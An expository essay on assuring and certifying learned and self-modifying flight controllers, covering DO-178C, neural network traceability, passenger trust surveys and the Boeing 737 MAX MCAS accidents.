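# Assurance and public trust in learning and self-modifying controllers for safety-critical functions

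## How aircraft controllers are built and certified

A controller is the algorithm that turns measurements of a machine into commands to that machine. Many controllers carry out safety-critical functions, whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as holding an airliner level, braking a car, or dosing a patient with insulin. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote the rule that the controller followed, and the rule stayed the same for as long as the machine was in service. Developers now also train controllers on data, and researchers have built some that keep changing after delivery. Assurance means the activities and evidence that justify confidence that the risk from such a system is acceptable. It is separate from acceptance, which is whether people will board the aircraft. Aviation has the most explicit assurance rules, so it is the best place to see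 which of them trained controllers disrupt.

### A feedback controller

An altitude-hold autopilot is about the simplest controller that an airline passenger depends on. The pilot selects an altitude, the altimeter supplies the actual one, and the controller commands a rate of climb in proportion to the difference:

$$v = K\,(h_{\text{target}} - h)$$

Here $h$ is the measured altitude, $v$ the commanded climb rate and $K$ the gain, which an engineer chooses. With $K$ = 0.1 per second, the controller commands an aircraft 100 feet too low to climb at 10 feet per second. The climb changes the altitude, the altimeter measures the new altitude, and the controller computes again, many times a second. This closed loop is called feedback. The commanded climb rate shrinks as the gap does, so the aircraft levels off gradually at the target altitude.

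A larger gain closes the gap faster, but only up to a point, because aircraft respond late. In a simplified model where the climb rate follows the command with a two-second delay, the control loop becomes unstable once the gain times the delay exceeds π/2, or a gain of about 0.8 per second. Above that value, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the next error, and the aircraft oscillates around its target by a growing amount.

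Two other parts of the autopilot don't depend on the gain $K$, so an engineer can check them without knowing whether $K$ was a good choice. The first is an authority limit, which caps the commanded rate of climb or descent at, say, 1,000 feet per minute. If the altimeter sticks at a reading 5,000 feet too low, the formula produces an absurd climb command of 500 feet per second, and the limit reduces it to about 17. The second is a disconnect switch, which disconnects the controller's output from the controls and returns the aircraft to the pilot.

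A single gain rarely suits a whole flight. For example, one gain converts the commanded climb rate into a movement of the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The force on the elevator grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a given deflection produces about four times as much force at 300 knots as at 150. Engineers therefore use gain scheduling. They choose a set of design points across the range of speeds and altitudes, work out suitable gains at each, and store them in a table. In flight, the software looks up the entry for the current conditions.

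Gain scheduling resembles adaptation, but Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) sharply distinguish the two in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A gain-scheduled controller picks among values that engineers set beforehand, while an adaptive controller refines its values in service using the aircraft's measured response. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) noted that gain scheduling was already in use but that no flight controllers with learning algorithms had been deployed commercially, and he attributed the difference to certification.

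### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear curve:

$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The multipliers $w$ are the weights, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is typically an S-shaped function. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, from the inputs (such as altitude error and airspeed) to the output (an elevator command). In a feedforward network, signals travel only in that direction, so the output depends only on the present inputs. Even a small network with five inputs, two intermediate layers of 50 neurons each and one output has 2,901 weights and offsets.

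Training sets the network's weights. In supervised learning, the developer assembles pairs of inputs and desired outputs, runs the inputs through the network, and measures the error $E$ between the actual and desired outputs. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Back-propagation computes these derivatives, working backwards from the output layer. The cycle repeats until the error is small enough. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step increases the error although a much better setting exists. The developer does not need to understand the process that generated the data, which Wilkinson and colleagues count as both a strength and a weakness.

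One example is an aircraft fuel gauge. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and the sensors are nonlinear, so no simple formula converts sensor readings into a quantity of fuel. The conventional solution is a very large look-up table. Goodrich and Barron Associates instead trained a network on data from the same detailed simulation that would have filled the table, and then froze it. The network needed far less computing capacity but extra proof. The developers checked it against data independent of the training set and calculated how far its output could stray between the test points.

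Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it the desired outputs. The algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. For altitude hold, the reward might deduct points for every foot of error and every abrupt movement of the elevator. An action may help or do harm only many seconds later, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each action in a long sequence contributed to the result. A hazard that the designer left out of both the reward and the simulator has no influence on what the network learns. Wilkinson and colleagues consider supervised learning easier to verify.

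### Failure classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Regulators certify computers and software only as parts of a whole aircraft or engine, as Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The safety analysis starts from failure conditions, which are the effects that failures would have on the aircraft and the people in it. The FAA's guidance on airliner systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failure conditions into five classes and limits the average probability of each.

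| Class | Effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (a reference value) |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
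| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and divided the allowance equally:

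$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Rushby derives the same number another way. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If none of a hundred catastrophic conditions is to occur in that time, the probability of each must be no more than about one in a billion per hour. Airliner types now include thousands of aircraft, which fly more hours a year and stay in service longer, but the figure has not changed. The FAA defends it by arguing that the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

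Other requirements apply alongside the probability ceiling. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and several failures with a shared cause count as one. A calculated probability below the ceiling is also insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No test programme before entry into service can observe the rate directly, because a billion hours is more than 114,000 years.

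### Safety assessment and assurance levels

Two documents from the engineering body SAE International organise the work that links the failure classes to the individual computer. One of them, ARP4761A, covers system safety assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or misbehaved, classify the resulting failure conditions, and look for the ways each could arise. A fault tree traces a failure condition down to the combinations of component failures that would produce it, while a failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways components can fail and traces their effects upward.

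If an uncommanded dive can occur only when two separate control channels fail in the same hour, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in a given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion, which is well within the target. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also look for causes that could disable both channels at once, such as a shared power supply.

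This arithmetic suits parts that wear out, but a software fault is present from delivery. If both channels run the same program, the same fault can disable both at once. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, from failures. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple device, but it is impossible or impractical for a complex one because engineers cannot determine all the system's states or would have to run too many tests. Developers instead use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors until confidence is adequate.

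Under ARP4754B, the companion document on developing aircraft and their systems, each component has a development assurance level that sets the rigour of its development. The level depends on the worst failure condition the component could cause: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for conditions with no effect on safety.

### Software assurance under DO-178C

Engineers analyze the system for hazards only down to a certain level of component. They don't examine the insides of those components for hazards, but write requirements for each one and demand that it implement them correctly. For software, the governing document is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

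The developer turns the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a software architecture and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then into source code and the executable program. Along the way, the developer records two-way links between each requirement and the code and tests that implement and check it, so an inspector can pick any line of code and find the requirement it serves. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists this practice, called traceability, under both development and verification.

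The developer derives tests from the requirements alone, then measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. At level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, altitude hold might engage only if the pilot has pressed the button, the altimeter reading is valid and the disconnect switch is off. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to test this: one with all three conditions satisfied, and three that each violate a different condition. Rushby points out that, besides forcing thorough testing, the measure can reveal code that no requirement calls for and that might run one day in circumstances nobody foresaw. The requirements must also be about as detailed as the code, or the tests would miss some of its branches.

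DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). Level E has none. The result of certification is a judgement on how the developer made and checked the software, not a failure probability for the code. A level A developer supplies more evidence of correctness than a level B developer, but does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

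Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA attempt to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated, found that the argument assumes justified confidence in the software's correctness is enough for safety, provided that the system-level process supplied the right requirements. If those requirements are wrong, software can meet them and still be unsafe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor, broadly as its requirements specified.

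Rushby and colleagues propose a way to connect the two scales. Let $p$ be the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, and $q$ the chance that it fails on a given flight if it does contain one. The probability of $n$ flights without a software failure is then

$$P(n) = p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate, so 99 percent confidence that the program is free of faults supports at least 99 percent confidence that it will not fail during the whole life of the fleet. On this account, extra objectives raise $p$. The three offered this explanation after the fact, as a hypothesis to try out on certifiers, and DO-178C gives no value for $p$.

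### Where a trained network breaks the chain

If a trained network replaces the altitude-hold formula, the safety assessment still applies, and the failure condition keeps its class, target and assurance level. The program that evaluates the network is a short routine of multiplications and additions that a developer can trace and test like any other. The trained weights are harder to assure. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, observe that these parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and that their meaning cannot be directly understood through mathematics.

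In the hand-written autopilot, the requirement never to command more than 1,000 feet per minute traces to one line of code. In the network, that behaviour, if training produced it at all, is spread across the 2,901 numbers that also shape everything else the network does, so an inspector cannot match any one weight to a requirement. A gain table also holds many numbers, but each is the gain for a particular speed and altitude and has a calculation behind it. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that inspection often cannot establish traceability for a network, so the developer has to demonstrate that the network's behaviour matches the behaviour specified.

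Machine learning also makes requirements and structural coverage less useful as evidence. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements. If the training data omit some rare combination of ice and turbulence, there may be no missing requirement for a reviewer to notice. Structural coverage exposes untested branches in ordinary code, but every neuron in a network takes part to some degree in every calculation, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage without exposing any gaps in testing. These problems arise even in a frozen feedforward network, which always gives the same output for the same input, so randomness does not cause them.

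The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional assurance assumes a designer "can explain every aspect of the system design". The developer of a neural network can explain the data, the training procedure and the test results, and regulators and standards bodies are now drafting objectives for machine learning around that kind of evidence. This work still concerns networks that do not change after development. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and Musliner, in a study for NASA, write that civil certification rests on the idea that developers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. If a controller keeps learning in service, its weights may differ within a month from those that engineers examined on the ground.

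## Why people accept autopilots

Passengers see none of the evidence that a manufacturer gives the regulator, and few could judge it if they did. There is only weak evidence for the common explanation that they accept autopilots because autopilots are predictable. If that explanation were right, controllers that learn would face trouble with the public as well as with certifiers. "Trust" can mean several different things, and the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

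### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. Trust usually leads to reliance, but a pilot who trusts the autopilot may still fly a short segment by hand because setting it up would take too long. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and Lee and See equate it with what the machine can actually do. Acceptance is a looser term for people's willingness to expose themselves to a system for any reason, including having no alternative.

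Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. Too much trust leads people to rely on automation too heavily, which *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course and run aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

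Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are common when designers overlook how rare the hazard is. Suppose a dangerous condition arises on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off falsely on one flight in 1,000. Crews will hear about ten false alarms for each real one, and they may well start to ignore the alarm.

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. For altitude hold, performance is the record of holding altitude, process is the feedback rule, and purpose is what the designers built it to do. Trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on one. A pilot can learn about all three, but a passenger has at most a vague impression of the record and cannot turn the autopilot on or off. Most of this research concerns operators, so it applies imperfectly to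 passengers.

### The FAA and EASA on the word "trust"

American and European regulators disagree about whether to use this vocabulary. The FAA writes that its 2024 roadmap "avoids mentioning trust in AI" out of concern about responsibility. It holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. When automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer, and calling AI a copilot suggests that the software itself might bear some of it. The FAA also worries that the term misleads pilots about malfunctions, since software fails in ways a human colleague would not.

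The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds its whole approach on "AI trustworthiness", which its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) calls a "key enabler of the societal acceptance of AI". The concept comes from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, which cover privacy, fairness and societal well-being as well as technical safety. EASA's version has four parts: an analysis of the application's safety, security and ethics; assurance of the learning process; human factors; and mitigation of the risk that remains because engineers cannot always see inside the "black box". The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also gives EASA a legal reason for this approach, and in November 2025 the agency responded to the Act by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

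Lee and See's definitions remove much of the disagreement between the FAA and EASA. The FAA objects to trust as an attitude towards a machine. EASA mostly asks for evidence of trustworthiness, which the FAA also demands but calls safety assurance. EASA (2026) itself warned a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that operators may trust AI outputs too much or too little.

EASA and the FAA do differ in two ways. EASA includes ethics, which the FAA leaves outside its roadmap, and EASA expects trustworthiness to bring acceptance. That expectation can be tested against evidence, and people have sometimes accepted bad machines and rejected good ones.

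### The argument from predictability

The common explanation of why people accept autopilots has three premises:

1. An autopilot is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever the starting state and inputs are the same. It is also bounded, because limits fixed in advance constrain what it can do.
2. A deterministic and bounded controller is predictable.
3. People accept autopilots because they are predictable.

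Describing the autopilot as deterministic is roughly right, although engineers use the word in more than one sense. The inference from determinism to predictability is weaker. EASA points out that a neural network with fixed weights may be deterministic and still give unpredictable outputs for new inputs.

Ordinary software can also surprise its users. On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew had probably meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot worked as designed, and an engineer with the specification could have predicted the descent, but the crew evidently did not. Predictability therefore depends on what a person knows about the controller as well as on the controller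 itself.

The claim that people accept autopilots because they are predictable is even harder to support, since predictable autopilots have usually also had a human pilot, a regulator and a good safety record. Testing it requires cases where predictability and these other factors did not occur together.

### Autopilots, automatic landing, lifts and fly-by-wire

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated his gyroscopic stabiliser near Paris on 18 June 1914. The stabiliser sensed when the aircraft tilted and moved the controls to level it. Sperry flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out onto the wing. Airlines began using autopilots in the early 1930s, mainly to relieve pilots on long flights. Nobody consulted the passengers, and a pilot stayed at the controls.

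Automatic landing was a bigger step, because an error close to the ground leaves no time to recover. British authorities in the 1960s required that it cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate they attributed to human pilots. On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers, at Heathrow. The mature system ran three autopilot channels side by side and disconnected any channel that disagreed with the other two. Crews used automatic landing in good visibility for years before regulators allowed it in dense fog, where a pilot might not see the runway in time to take over.

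This history fits the predictability explanation and its rivals equally well. The landing system was deterministic and bounded, but it also had a demanding safety target, a regulator, pilots in their seats, and years of practice in clear weather.

Lifts make a better test, because few machines are so tightly bounded. The car runs on fixed rails, and a safety brake of the kind Elisha Otis demonstrated in the 1850s grips them if the rope fails. Push-button lifts that needed no attendant were in use by the 1890s, but large buildings kept attendants for another half-century. In September 1945 a strike by about 15,000 New York lift operators and other building workers shut down much of the city's office work and gave owners a strong reason to do without attendants. Automatic lifts spread through office buildings in the 1950s, with emergency stop buttons and telephones to reassure riders.

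Fear was only one cause of the delay in adopting lifts without attendants. Attendants also lined the car up with the floor and helped coordinate traffic, and good automatic control for a whole bank of lifts came late. Still, lifts were deterministic and bounded for decades before most office workers rode in them without an attendant. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), a NASA presentation, uses lifts, which carry two billion passengers a day, to illustrate the claim that AI will not spread in safety-critical aviation until developers can properly assure it. The example supports the idea that assurance comes before mass adoption, but it also suggests that assurance may not be enough.

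The A320 entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with fully digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation the computers also prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits, such as a bank of 67 degrees. Within months, an A320 crashed during a low, slow flypast at an air show at Habsheim, France, killing three of the 136 people on board. Investigators blamed how the crew flew the display, and a long public dispute followed about the computers' role.

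By late 2025 Airbus had delivered more than 12,000 A320-family aircraft. Passengers have evidently accepted these aircraft even though the pilots cannot override every computer limit in normal operation, but they have not had to accept an aircraft without pilots.

### Surveys on airliners without pilots

In most surveys, majorities say they would not fly without a pilot. In a 2017 survey of 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54 percent said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17 percent said they would try one (Fox Business, *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*). UBS expected that a majority might be willing by the middle of the century (Fortune, 2017).

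Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners* (2018) reports that 81 percent of 1,109 US adults surveyed said they would be uncomfortable on a pilotless airliner, while 15 percent said they would be comfortable. Asked about discounts, 77 percent said they would still refuse to fly without a pilot if fares were 10 percent cheaper, and 66 percent said they would refuse if fares were 30 percent cheaper.

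Later results are similar. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2024) publicised a global survey by the International Transport Workers' Federation in which 76 percent of respondents said they would not feel comfortable without a pilot on board. ALPA's president wrote in Fortune (2024) that nearly 80 percent of US adults in a poll for the union would feel less safe on a remotely operated plane.

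*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), from Kingston University London, combined a survey of 312 passengers with interviews of 15 pilots. Only 23 percent of the passengers were willing to fly without a pilot. Fourteen of the pilots agreed that automation improves safety, and 12 opposed removing human pilots entirely. In 2026, YouGov found that 65 percent of Americans definitely would not let AI fly their passenger plane without human review or oversight, and 57 percent said the same about AI driving them and their family on the highway.

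A large survey by the engineering software company Ansys found wider acceptance. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that, of more than 22,000 people polled in 11 markets, seven in ten would fly in an autonomous aircraft during their lifetime and 58 percent within a decade. The long horizon probably explains some of the gap, since people can agree to fly in 2050 without picturing today's technology. Sponsorship may also explain some of it, because ALPA, which paid for the Ipsos poll, represents pilots whose jobs are at stake, and Ansys sells tools for developing autonomous systems. All these surveys measure what people say about flights they cannot yet book.

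Even so, the majorities against pilotless flight are a problem for the predictability explanation. People reject pilotless airliners even though these could run entirely on conventional deterministic software with fixed limits, and most of the survey questions don't imply otherwise. A defender of the explanation could reply that a pilotless airliner would need far more automation than an autopilot provides, so the two cases differ in more than whether a pilot is present.

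### Pilots, regulators and the safety record

Experiments come closer to isolating the pilot's effect. Wynns and Amir (2024), in *From Fear to Trust*, asked people to imagine an airliner landing at night in fog. One group read that a human pilot was landing it, another that the autopilot was, and a control group wasn't told who was flying. Across two studies with 2,431 participants, people felt less safe with the autopilot, and their general anxiety, education and flying experience didn't change the effect. Yet autopilots have proven safety advantages in night landings with poor visibility. In a further study of 1,208 people, describing the pilot and autopilot as a team made participants feel safer, apparently because they worried less that the pilot wasn't paying attention.

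People trust autopilots in some settings. Winter, Rice and Reid, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked participants to imagine a flight and rate their trust in several devices, including the autopilot, the flaps and the landing gear. Participants in the control condition, where nothing went wrong, had high trust in all of them. Perhaps passengers are content with the autopilot as one piece of equipment among many, but grow uneasy when someone draws their attention to it at a dangerous moment.

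Ignorance may therefore be part of why people accept autopilots. But researchers writing in Undark (2019) found that about 60 percent of passengers were unwilling to fly on an autonomous airliner, and attributed this to a lack of knowledge about automation. They expected people to feel better once they knew more about its benefits. Wynns and Amir's results suggest that the effect depends on what people learn. Learning only that an autopilot was landing the plane made people uneasy, while learning how the crew works with it helped.

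Passengers also have little choice, since airlines do not sell tickets for hand-flown flights. In a February 2026 YouGov survey of 2,210 US adults for The Points Guy (2026), a travel site, 45 percent of flyers said that recent safety incidents had made them more nervous, while 13 percent reported choosing another form of transport. People's willingness to fly is therefore poor evidence that they trust autopilots.

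The safety record seems to affect public trust less directly than one might expect. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 89 percent of Americans rated air travel safe and 88 percent rated road travel safe, although driving kills far more people per mile. The gap was wider for "very safe", at 46 percent against 31. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) found that about six in ten rated plane travel safe, the same as for cars. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce small differences in trust. Airlines, insurers and regulators follow the record much more closely, and they decide which aircraft passengers can board.

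Regulation may help explain why people accept autopilots, even though public confidence in regulators is limited. AP-NORC found that the public had the most confidence in pilots to maintain air safety and the least in the federal government. Fortune (2025), reporting the same poll, put the share with at least moderate confidence in federal agencies at just over half, down from about six in ten a year earlier. But Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing the ability of any particular engineer. Passengers probably trust pilots for the same reason, since they rarely know anything about the two people in the cockpit.

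Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 crews and found that they felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it. Selection could explain some of this, if pilots who dislike automation avoid such aircraft.

Familiarity may also explain why people are more relaxed about trains. London's Docklands Light Railway has run automatically, with a member of staff on board, since 1987. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found most Londoners comfortable with self-driving trains and Tubes, especially if staff were on board. In the Ipsos poll, 82 percent of Americans thought rail well suited to automation, compared with 19 percent for aircraft. The predictability explanation has some merit here, because a train follows a track and, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop if something fails.

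### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX casts doubt on the idea that software earns acceptance by being deterministic. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings generated extra lift. This made the control column feel too light as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the force on it to build steadily.

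Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was too high. The same readings always produced the same command.

On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots repeatedly countered it before losing control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and cut electrical power to the stabiliser motor, which stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

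After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use that procedure. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crew followed part of the procedure. The aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the manual trim wheel almost impossible to turn. The crew restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two accidents killed 346 people in total.

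The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The ban on catastrophic single failures did not rule this out, because Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as merely "major". The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

The limits on MCAS also failed to bound its effect, because they applied to each activation and not to the total movement. Boeing's early design could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the company raised this to 2.5 degrees during flight testing so that MCAS would work at low speed. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later. Two uncorrected activations were enough to bring the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit.

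The pilots could not have predicted any of this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual with the FAA's agreement. Boeing had also tried to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* noted criticism of Boeing for not adequately training crews on the software. MCAS was entirely predictable to an engineer with the source code, but the crew of flight 610 could not identify why their aircraft kept diving.

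The accidents also damaged confidence in the regulator. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. That December, The New York Times reported that 40 percent of regular flyers in Boeing's research were unwilling to board a MAX.

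The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after a 20-month grounding, and EASA followed in January 2021. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it now moves the stabiliser only as far as pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Boeing described MCAS in the manual, and regulators required simulator training. Airlines filled the aircraft again after it returned to service.

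MCAS was already fully deterministic before the crashes, so none of these changes made it more so. But determinism did help engineers repair it. They could feed the recorded sensor readings into the old software, reproduce the fatal commands, and check that the new version behaved differently. This suggests a more modest version of the predictability argument, in which determinism helps engineers find and remove faults, and over decades this builds the record that airlines and regulators act on. If a controller had been changing its own parameters in flight, investigators would have needed to recover its parameters at the moment of the crash as well as the sensor readings.

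## What deterministic, learned, learning and self-modifying mean

Strictly speaking, "deterministic" means only that the same starting state and inputs always give the same output. This property helped engineers repair MCAS. People also use the word to imply that a controller is predictable, bounded, explainable or unchanging. A controller can have some of these properties without the others, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about machine learning.

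### Five properties

Repeatability is determinism in this strict sense. EASA defines it in nearly the same way in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, but mentions only the inputs. Wilkinson and colleagues add the starting state, which matters because many controllers have memory. An altitude-hold autopilot, for instance, may keep a running total of past altitude errors so that it can correct a small but persistent one. Two identical altimeter readings can then produce different commands. If $u$ stands for the inputs, $x$ for the stored state and $y$ for the output, a repeatable controller follows

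$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k, u_k)$$

at each time step $k$, with nothing random in $f$ or $g$.

Predictability is the degree to which someone can correctly forecast what the controller will do. EASA lists missing information and excessive complexity as limits on it. The relevant forecaster here is an analyst who has the complete design, not a pilot.

A bounded controller cannot issue commands, or bring the machine into states, outside limits fixed in advance. Limits on commands don't automatically limit states. An autopilot that cannot command a climb or descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute can still take an aircraft 10,000 feet from its assigned altitude in ten minutes.

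EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The right detail and timing depend heavily on the audience. A pilot may need a reason within seconds, while an accident investigator can spend months on the network's internal calculations.

Finally, a controller is unchanging if $f$ and $g$ stay the same throughout its service. The running total of altitude errors changes $x$ but not $f$ or $g$, so nobody calls that autopilot a learning system. The distinction between learning and unchanging controllers is partly a matter of convention, because a controller's adjustable parameters can also be counted as part of $x$. Described that way, a controller that learns by a fixed rule with no random steps is repeatable too, since the same initial parameters and flight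 history always lead to the same commands. A learning controller can therefore be deterministic, but as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, only someone who knows its learning history can predict its performance.

### Hard cases

| Example | Repeatable | Predictable | Bounded | Explainable | Unchanging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen neural network | Yes, on suitable hardware | Poorly, on new inputs | Needs added limits or a proof | Poorly | Yes |
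| Multithreaded program | Not always | Mostly | If designed to be | Yes | Yes |
| Random choices inside hard limits | No | Only to within the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chaotic formula | Yes | Only a few steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model sampled at random | No | Poorly | Needs added limits | Poorly | Yes |
| Controller that learns by a fixed rule | Yes, given its history | Partly | Needs added limits or a proof | Partly | No |

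The frozen neural network causes the most confusion. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that its errors are systematic, because an input that it gets wrong once will produce the same wrong answer every time. A failure probability for such a network comes from how often the difficult inputs $u$ turn up:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{u} \mathbf{1}[f(u)\ \text{is wrong}]\; P(u)$$

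The bracketed term is 1 for every input that the network gets wrong and 0 for the rest. Pai's example is a network that detects No Entry signs in images from a taxiing aircraft. Suppose it misses every sign lit by low sun, and such images make up one in 1,000 at one airport and one in 50 at another. The network then fails 20 times as often at the second airport, although the network itself is the same.

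Repeatability is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a camera never takes exactly the same picture twice. Engineers would like nearly identical inputs to give nearly identical outputs, a property that EASA calls stability of the model:

$$\|u' - u\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(u') - f(u)\| < \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is a small difference between two inputs, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable difference between the outputs. A network can be repeatable and still fail this test, for example by recognising a sign in one image and missing it in the next, nearly identical image.

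The Air Current, an aviation news service, adds that the hardware must be suitable. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1. A processor that adds thousands of products in whatever order they become ready may therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

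A frozen network on suitable hardware produces the same output for the same input. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) asserts that a network trained on data can't be assumed to do this. The reason it gives is that the network's behaviour doesn't follow directly from written requirements, which is a problem of traceability.

Training usually involves chance. Developers start from random weights and present the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Each network is repeatable once frozen. This may be why the FAA roadmap describes such networks as deterministic and also refers to "the stochastic nature of AI".

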